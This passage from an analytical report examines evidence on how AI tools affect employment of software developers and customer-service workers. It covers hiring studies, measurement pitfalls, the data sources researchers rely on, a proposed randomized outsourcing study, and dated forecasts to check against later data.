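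The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. The gap falls to 9 points when the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Part of the 18-point gap may come from something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the work graduates do, in which case allowing for education removes some of AI's effect. The researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, so they treat the two numbers as a range.

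Even before ChatGPT, employment of young workers followed a different path in the exposed occupations. It grew much faster than in other occupations early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 that advantage had shrunk to about its 2018 and 2019 level. The researchers argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, whereas young workers' employment in the exposed occupations kept falling relative to other occupations for more than three years. The dashboard also includes a caution from an earlier version of the study that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and causes other than AI probably explain the earlier ones.

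The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and it includes only firms that stayed with ADP for the whole period, so it misses new companies. If AI helps small new firms hire graduates, these data would not show it. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. In professional, information and financial services, which include many software jobs, the two sources agree closely, at 21 and 23 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration.

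The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that since they improved the data, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Like other American job counts, the payroll data do not separate customer service jobs lost to software from those moved abroad.

### Studies that find little or no change

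Smaller government samples show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the monthly household survey. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Layoffs did not explain the fall; fewer young people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the labour force, for example from college. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

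Other researchers have looked at the whole labour market and found stability. The Budget Lab at Yale measured how far the mix of American occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' account for Brookings, reports more continuity than disruption. A later Traders Union article, *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, reports that the Lab found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in 2023 and 2024 to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports almost no effect on either in 11 exposed occupations.

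These results are compatible with large losses among young workers. If software companies hire 40-year-old developers instead of 23-year-old ones, the number of developers does not change, so a measure of the mix of occupations stays the same.

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) of the Federal Reserve tested whether adopting AI affected job advertisements at about a million American firms between 2023 and 2025. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it had asked for AI skills in an earlier advertisement. Those firms later advertised slightly more jobs, but even if AI had caused the whole increase, it would have raised postings by about 0.1% at most. Liu and Webber think the link more likely reflects the kind of firm that invests in AI. They counted all of a firm's advertisements together, so a firm that replaced ten junior coding jobs with ten sales jobs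 would show no change.

### How the same firms can give opposite answers

Some studies find that firms that adopt AI grow faster, and others find that they hire less. Both findings can be true of the same firms, even if AI affects neither their growth nor their hiring.

Two hypothetical firms each have 100 engineers, and 10 leave each firm every year. The first hires 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, which brings it to 120 engineers. In 2023 it buys an AI tool that has no effect, and it goes back to hiring 10 a year. The second never buys the tool, hires 10 a year throughout and stays at 100. Hiring at the first firm has halved since it adopted AI, yet it has more engineers than it started with while the second has not grown. The tool could therefore appear to reduce hiring or to increase employment, depending on which measure is used.

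Something similar happened at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied. Those that later bought Copilot hired heavily in 2021, then slowed their hiring sharply in 2022, before Copilot was on sale. The researchers applied the common methods to their own data to see what results they would get.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm before and after it adopted Copilot | about −5% | about +2% |
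| Eventual adopters and other firms, before and after ChatGPT's release | about −10% | about +7% |
| Firms past their contract review and firms still waiting | −7.6% | −1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |

Researchers using the first two methods could study the same firms and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI destroys or creates jobs. The same problem affects comparisons of headcount growth at firms that adopt AI and firms that do not, such as the one in Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). It also affects studies that link heavy AI spending to faster growth, because a rich company can afford both software and staff.

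Comparing occupations leads to a different mistake, which is to count a general slump in technical hiring as an effect of AI. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, ten months before Copilot's business launch. It also fell at companies that never bought Copilot, where the average monthly hiring rate went from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. A study that compares programmers with nurses will attribute this slump to AI, since programmers are more exposed to AI. Crane and Soto tried to avoid the problem by comparing coders with colleagues in the same industry, and the Stanford researchers did so by comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupations. But a general hiring slump hurts newcomers most, because they are looking for a first job, so the comparison by age does not completely remove the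 slump's effect.

Using contract reviews avoids both mistakes because it compares firms that nearly all faced the same slump and differ mainly in when they could easily buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon's study is therefore the strongest evidence on cause, though it covers one tool and its estimates are imprecise.

### Why novices gain most from AI and lose most in hiring

The clearest falls in hiring are among beginners, even though AI might be expected to make companies want more of them. In the support-agent study, AI helped the least skilled workers most and the most skilled hardly at all.

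The least skilled support agents resolved 36% more cases an hour with AI. At that rate, a company would need 26% fewer of these agents to handle the same number of cases.

A company could also give beginners some of the work that experienced staff used to do, since beginners now cost less per completed task. That is plausible in a call centre, where new and experienced agents handle similar chats. It is harder in software, where junior and senior engineers have different jobs. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior engineers mostly receive separate coding tasks that someone else has specified and can check. Senior engineers combine coding with designing the system and coordinating teams.

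Suppose a senior engineer spends an hour explaining a task to a junior engineer and an hour checking the result, while the junior engineer takes two days to write the code. With Copilot, the junior engineer finishes in one day. But if the senior engineer can now write the code with Copilot in two hours, there is no reason to hand over the task. A test of junior engineers' speed would show that it had doubled, even though the company no longer needs them for this work.

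The Stanford researchers offer a related explanation based on the kinds of knowledge workers have. Recent graduates mainly bring knowledge from courses and textbooks, which language models have also learned from written material. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer will object to a change or why an old system behaves oddly. In the payroll data, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on practice. The first result disappears when the researchers control for education, so it is weak support for the theory, but the second remains.

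This explanation seems less suited to call centres. The support agents' AI assistant learned good habits from top performers' chats, so it spread the kind of unwritten knowledge that is supposed to stay with experienced workers. If such tools became common, a call centre might prefer lower-paid beginners with AI to experienced agents. But the number of young American customer service workers has fallen, which suggests that other factors matter more, perhaps because AI handles simple cases alone or because the work has moved abroad.

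Crane and Soto suggest that some companies may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. This probably also hurts beginners most. A company may decide that training a graduate for two years isn't worthwhile if AI could soon do the work, even if the graduate would be useful today.

The remaining entry-level jobs are changing too. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. They used a language model to estimate each job's exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, average exposure fell. About half of the fall came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and about 40% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Employers mainly changed which senior jobs they advertised, but for junior jobs they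 also changed the tasks.

Companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually have fewer experienced engineers to promote. Raymond and Dillon think this shortage could lead them to hire beginners again. But each company has a reason to let its competitors train engineers and then recruit them, so the shortage may have to become severe before hiring recovers.

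## Which data would tell a lasting rise from a temporary one

Economists who expect AI to add jobs permanently and those who expect a short boom both predict that employment will rise over the next few years. Headcounts therefore cannot show who is right until a boom has ended or lasted a long time. But the two groups disagree about why staffing changes, and researchers could measure those causes much earlier.

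A call centre's staffing depends on how many contacts arrive and how many minutes of human time each one takes. Imagine two centres that each start with 100 agents:

| Year | Centre A: contacts | Centre A: human time per contact | Centre A: agents | Centre B: contacts | Centre B: human time per contact | Centre B: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% | −6% | 103 | +10% | −6% | 103 |
| 2 | +10% | −6% | 107 | +12% | −8% | 107 |
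| 3 | +10% | −6% | 111 | +14% | −10% | 109 |
| 4 | +10% | −6% | 114 | +14% | −16% | 105 |

After three years the headcounts differ by about 1%, too small a difference for a national survey to detect. But human time per contact is falling much faster in Centre B, and the fall has sped up every year, so the centre can keep growing only if its contacts also grow faster each year. When contact growth levels off in the fourth year, the centre starts to shrink.

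A third centre might grow by 3% a year only because its client sells more phones. Contacts would then rise at the same rate, while the time per contact stayed the same.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below makes the same comparison for the other things researchers could measure. For software, a "case" means a finished project or a program that someone maintains. *Separations* are workers leaving a firm, whether they quit or are dismissed.

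| Indicator | Lasting rise | Temporary rise | Growth unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases closed without a person | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising with each new model | Little change |
| Cases per worker | Rise steadily | Rise faster and faster | Little change |
| Revenue per worker | Rises more slowly than cases per worker | Rises fastest as staff numbers fall | Follows contract rates and currencies |
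| Price per case | Falls, and clients buy much more | Falls, then flattens once AI fees are most of the cost | Follows wages and exchange rates |
| Contact volume | Keeps growing faster than cases per worker | Grows faster at first, then more slowly | Grows about as fast as headcount |
| Hires and separations | Hires stay above separations | Hires drop below separations, often without layoffs | Both follow the economy |
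| Entry-level share of hires | Falls, then recovers | Keeps falling | Follows the usual hiring cycle |
| Pay and hours | Rise for beginners too | Rise for experienced staff, then stall | Follow similar occupations |
| Vacancies and filled jobs | Filled jobs follow vacancies up | Vacancies fall first, filled jobs later | Both follow the wider market |
| Onshore and offshore headcount | The combined total rises | The combined total rises, then falls | Work moves to the cheaper country and the total barely changes |

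No single measure is decisive, and the entry-level share is among the weakest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises a study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who found that the junior share of hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the fall. It also describes newer work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that young workers in Denmark lost ground in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. A falling junior share is therefore a sign of AI's effect only if it falls further at firms that adopt AI than at similar firms that do not.

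Pay can rise in a shrinking occupation as well as a growing one, partly because the mix of staff can change. Suppose a team has four junior engineers on $80,000 and six senior ones on $150,000. If two juniors leave and the company does not replace them, average pay rises by almost 9% although nobody has had a raise. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a website that combines many people's predictions about American jobs, expect fewer software developers by 2035 but a median hourly wage almost 10% above its 2025 level, compared with 3% for all employees.

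Data on working hours have a different problem, which Metaculus forecasters call "dark leisure". People who finish their work early with AI may stay at their desks and do something else, because they gain nothing by telling their employer. Surveys would then record a full working week even though people were working less. This matters more for software engineers than for call-centre agents, since call centres usually log how agents spend their time.

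Comparing onshore and offshore jobs requires data on the same clients in every country, because a job that moves from Texas to Manila raises the Philippine count without any new demand. Such moves could keep offshore hiring strong for years, even if they involved only a fraction of the customer service jobs that American companies keep in-house. Only 8% of American customer service representatives work in business support services, the industry that includes specialist call-centre firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other 2.45 million work mostly for retailers, insurers and other companies directly, though many of them serve customers in person.

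### Which indicators should turn first

Human time per case and the share of cases AI closes alone should change first, within weeks of a company installing a better system. Prices change later, when a contract comes up for renewal or a client threatens to leave. Demand takes longer to change, because a client has to notice the lower price and then decide to open a chat line or serve a new country.

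Vacancies and hires should change direction before headcount does, because a manager can stop advertising in a day but headcount falls only as people leave. In a centre with 1,000 agents and 40% annual turnover, a hiring freeze cuts monthly hires from about 33 to zero, while headcount falls by only 3% in the first month. Turnover is lower in software jobs, so the delay is longer, about two years by Raymond and Dillon's estimate.

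Few companies publish handling times, so hiring data are the earliest public signal for most of the industry. Researchers have to read them together with separations, because hiring also falls when fewer workers leave. If an AI assistant makes the job less stressful and annual turnover at the 1,000-agent centre drops from 40% to 30%, the centre needs 300 recruits a year instead of 400 to keep the same number of agents.

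An early sign of a lasting rise would also be that human time per case fell more slowly, even as companies installed newer models, while contacts continued to grow. Another would be that hires stayed above separations after each major release. Two or three generations of models would be a much better test than one, since the first release could affect only the easiest work.

### Where the numbers come from

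Several official surveys could supply parts of this evidence. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people they hired and lost (the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS) and what jobs their staff do (the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, or OEWS). The monthly Current Population Survey collects data from households on people's jobs, pay and hours. In India, the Reserve Bank surveys companies that export software and outsourced services.

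| What it measures | Series and publisher | Frequency | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases closed without a person | Company results, such as Airbnb's | Quarterly | Few companies publish it, and each defines "resolved" itself |
| Contact volume | No regular public series; some companies give figures | Irregular | Companies count contacts differently |
| Revenue per worker | Outsourcers' annual reports, such as Concentrix's | Yearly | Mixes price with output; takeovers add staff |
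| Price per case | ISG's figures for outsourcing contracts | Quarterly | Contract value mixes price with quantity |
| Hires and separations | JOLTS, Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | Covers industries, not occupations |
| Entry-level employment | Payroll dashboard, Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP | Monthly | Leaves out young companies |
| Pay and hours | Current Population Survey, Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | Small samples for any one job |
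| Vacancies | Job postings, Indeed | Daily | Some advertisements lead to no hire |
| Filled jobs | OEWS, Bureau of Labor Statistics | Yearly | Slow to register change; omits the self-employed |
| Philippine outsourcing jobs | Industry count, IBPAP | Yearly | No published method |
| Philippine outsourcing jobs | Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry, Philippine Statistics Authority | Yearly | Appears about two years late; far lower count |
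| Indian outsourcing | Survey of software and service exports, Reserve Bank of India | Yearly | Measures revenue, not jobs |

The Philippine trade association's numbers also change between releases. Ammachchi, in July 2026, gives job growth of 4.4% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.6% for 2026, while the IBPAP overview implies just under 4% and 2.6%. These gaps are large when growth is only 3 or 4%. The official survey has a clearer method, but its figures for 2026 will probably not appear until about 2029. The Philippine Statistics Authority's household survey is faster and might reveal one hidden loss of work, because workers on floating status could report that they have a job but worked no hours.

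India has no comparable official count of outsourcing staff. Its household survey, the Periodic Labour Force Survey, records each worker's industry but samples few call-centre workers. Estimates from staffing firms fill the gap. HAN Digital's *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026), which draws on company results and information from over 350 firms, forecast that the industry would add fewer than 70,000 workers between April and September 2026, compared with about 95,000 a year earlier. HAN Digital attributes the slowdown partly to AI, which lets firms do more with existing teams. Such a slowdown would be an early sign that a rise in employment was temporary, but weak demand from American clients would also slow hiring. Distinguishing the two requires data on how much work the teams finished.

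American industry data do not show most customer service jobs separately. JOLTS puts outsourced call centres in a sector that also contains law firms and temporary-staffing agencies, and it counts an insurer's own agents under insurance. For software, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes quarterly estimates of business investment, including software that companies write for themselves. Researchers could use these estimates to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that total spending on software will rise. But statisticians value in-house software at what it cost to make. If AI halved the cost of a project and companies built twice as many, measured investment would not change.

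### Faults that could hide a turning point

The OEWS survey is the most detailed count of American jobs by occupation, but its estimates are slow to show change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each May estimate combines that month's data with data from the five previous half-yearly rounds, so the information on what jobs people do is about 15 months old on average. If companies suddenly began cutting developers, the first estimate afterwards would be based mostly on answers from before the cuts. The Bureau warns that this limits the survey's use for tracking change over time.

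Job titles change as well. The survey takes three years to fully adopt new occupation codes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so some years mix old and new definitions. New codes can't fix the problem if a company renames its support agents "AI operations specialists" and gives them partly different work, because some will drop out of the customer service category while still working at the same company. Researchers can reduce the error by grouping people by the tasks they do, as Crane and Soto did with programming, or by following the same workers from year to year.

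The survey also covers only employees. If a developer leaves a bank and sells apps alone, the survey records a lost job. The household survey would still count the developer. The Census Bureau's yearly Nonemployer Statistics count businesses without staff, but by industry and after a long delay. Levie and Slok expect many small new firms, so leaving out one-person businesses would understate any gain.

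Household surveys reach too few people in narrow groups to reliably show modest changes in employment. If a survey reaches 100 young developers, chance alone will often move the count by 10 in either direction, so a real fall of 10% would be impossible to distinguish from noise. Averaging a year of monthly surveys reduces the noise but delays the discovery of a turning point.

Payroll records avoid small samples. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard covers about 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations. But it includes only firms with five years of records at ADP, so a company founded when ChatGPT came out cannot enter before late 2027, and a firm that closes drops out.

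Exposure scores do not fill these gaps, because they do not measure how buyers respond when an occupation's work gets cheaper. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges this limit in its measures. It places both developers and customer service representatives in its most exposed group, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth for developers and decline for representatives.

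The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five earlier measures, three based on what AI could do and two on how people use it. The first three are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023, before there were agents that complete whole tasks. The categories also do not separate full automation from assistance, and the Bureau warns against reading them as employment forecasts. Goldman Sachs economists, as reported by the Daily Herald, do separate the two. They found that vacancies had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can substitute for workers, and had fallen more gradually where it assists them. This distinction is more useful than a single score, but it does not measure how demand responds.

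### A study that could identify cause in outsourcing

Experiments in call centres have compared agents or chats, so they measure how fast people work with AI but not how much service clients buy. Clients decide that for a whole account, meaning the contract and the team that serves one client. A study of employment would therefore have to vary AI use between accounts.

An outsourcer that plans to give AI to all its accounts over 18 months could group accounts of similar size, language and location, then randomly choose which accounts in each group start each quarter. At any point, researchers would compare accounts assigned to start by then with those assigned to start later, even though some clients would refuse or delay. Otherwise, AI's effect could look better than it is, because the clients most eager for AI may be growing anyway.

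This lottery would show AI's effect on staffing but not the effect of any lower prices it allows, because the outsourcer might keep the savings. A separate lottery could give half of the accounts an 8% price cut for a year, whether or not they had AI. The change in contacts would show how strongly clients respond to price. Accounts with AI but no price cut would show whether faster or better service alone brings in more contacts.

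The researchers would need to record:

- every contact, including those AI closes alone, and whether the customer returned with the same problem within a week;
- human minutes per contact, including time spent supervising or correcting the AI;
- the price on the client's bill and the fee for the AI tool;
- hires, separations and transfers by experience, along with pay and paid hours;
- contacts that the client's own staff and its other suppliers handled.

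The last item would be the hardest to collect, since the client would have to share it. Without it, work that moved from another supplier would look like new demand. Transfers matter because an outsourcer may move agents from accounts with AI to accounts that have yet to get it. Staff numbers would then fall in the first group and rise in the second, so comparing the two would exaggerate the job losses.

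The study would also have to be large. Suppose the number of agents on an account typically changes by about 20% a year in either direction, for reasons unrelated to AI. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 6% effect, about the size of the gain or loss in the earlier worked example, the study would need around 350 accounts, half with AI and half without. Concentrix has more than 2,000 clients, so one big supplier could run it, though many clients would probably object to having their prices set at random.

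A single rollout would measure only one generation of tools. To test whether a rise lasts, the outsourcer could randomly choose a new set of accounts at each major upgrade to stay on the old version for six months. If early upgrades added staff and later ones removed them, the results would match Amodei's prediction. If human time per case stopped falling much while contacts kept growing, the results would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's. Six months gives clients little time to find new uses for cheaper service, so the study would probably underestimate gains in demand. Keeping a few accounts on the old version for two years would help, if any clients agreed.

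If no outsourcer would run a lottery, researchers could use contract renewal dates, much as Raymond and Dillon used the dates of software reviews. A client whose contract ends in January can renegotiate for AI sooner than one whose contract ends in October. But renewals change prices and staffing even without new technology. To measure that effect and subtract it, researchers would need records of renewals from before AI tools arrived.

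### Forecasts with dates attached

Some existing numerical forecasts can be checked against later data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, covers 2025 to 2035 but gives no figures for the years in between, so the table spreads the projected growth in software developer jobs evenly over the decade. The Metaculus forecasts are from 5 December 2026, and all changes are relative to 2025.

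| US software developers | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, growth spread evenly | +2% | +5% | +10% |
| Metaculus, median forecast | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% |
| Metaculus, middle half of the forecast range | −6.5% to +2.5% | −21.9% to +5.3% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Number of Metaculus forecasters | 42 | 45 | 61 |

By 2035, the Bureau's and Metaculus's forecasts differ by about 350,000 jobs. The Bureau's figure is above the top of Metaculus's middle range, so Metaculus forecasters collectively put the chance of growth that strong below one in four. That range is very wide, though, and includes modest growth.

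Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that it assumes productivity and technology will advance at their historical pace. It adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence, and it does not intend the projections as forecasts. If they turn out wrong, that may show only that the future differed from the past.

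Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* lists forecasters' main reasons for their predictions, including developers' high pay, which makes them tempting to cut, and the fast adoption of AI in software. Forecasters also mention that cheaper software could lead to more projects, which would raise the number of developers, but they mostly do not expect this effect to outweigh the others.

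The Bureau of Labor Statistics and Metaculus forecasts have moved closer together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) projected that developer employment would grow 17.9% from 2023 to 2033. Its projection for 2024 to 2034 was 15.8%, and its latest is 10%. When Metaculus launched the hub, it reported forecasts that the three occupations with the worst prospects, including software developers, would shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035. The average forecast for those three is now a fall of about 9.6%.

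The Bureau projects a rise over the decade, while the Metaculus median is already below the 2025 level in 2027. Neither forecast shows the short boom that Amodei's account implies, in which developer numbers rise for some years and then fall steeply. Some forecasters may expect that pattern, but a median for each date would hide it.

The 2027 figure will probably be a weak test, because the Bureau's +2% lies within the middle range of Metaculus forecasts. The Metaculus questions use OEWS data, and the May 2027 survey should appear in 2028. Half of its six rounds will predate 2026, so it may miss a recent change. The 2030 figure, which should appear in 2031, will be a stronger test. A fall of 10% would be hard to reconcile with the Bureau's projection, and a rise of 5% would be near the top of what Metaculus forecasters consider likely.

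The Bureau's projections also include the self-employed, while the OEWS data that Metaculus uses do not. If many developers left companies to work for themselves, employment could fall on Metaculus's measure and stay level on the Bureau's. The Metaculus questions ask only how many jobs there will be, so a pessimistic forecast could prove correct because of a recession rather than AI. To separate AI's effect from others, Metaculus also asks what would happen to total American employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The median forecast for 2035 is a rise of 0.7%, compared with a fall of 2.2% without that condition. Metaculus does not ask this about software developers.

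Metaculus has no forecast for customer service representatives to compare with the Bureau's projection. The Bureau expects their number to fall from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, mainly because self-service systems will handle more simple tasks. It also expects some companies to keep in-house service centres for complicated requests. Employers could make the whole cut without layoffs by leaving about one in twenty vacated jobs unfilled.

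That projection could fail much sooner than the one for developers. The Daily Herald reports that the OEWS survey counted 130,180 fewer representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, almost as many as the Bureau expects to be lost over the following decade. Part of that fall could come from the survey's method or from work moving abroad. destinationCRM's *AI Is Causing a Major Shift in Customer Service* reports that the research firm Forrester also found signs of decline, with vacancies in the occupation 10% below their pre-pandemic level and pay stagnant since mid-2025. If the May 2026 and May 2027 surveys show further falls of 4 or 5% a year, employment will be below the Bureau's projected 2035 level by May 2027. The Bureau will also publish projections for 2026 to 2036 in 2027.

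For the Philippines, the test is where employment falls within the association's 2028 range of 1.85 to 2.14 million workers. The association should publish its count for that year in 2029, and the official survey should follow perhaps two years later. A total near 2.14 million would suggest that demand was keeping up with productivity, provided that the Philippines had not simply taken work from other countries. A total near 1.85 million would suggest that the rise had ended only if both revenue and the number of cases had grown. If cases had fallen, clients might have moved their work to another country or automated it without an outsourcer.
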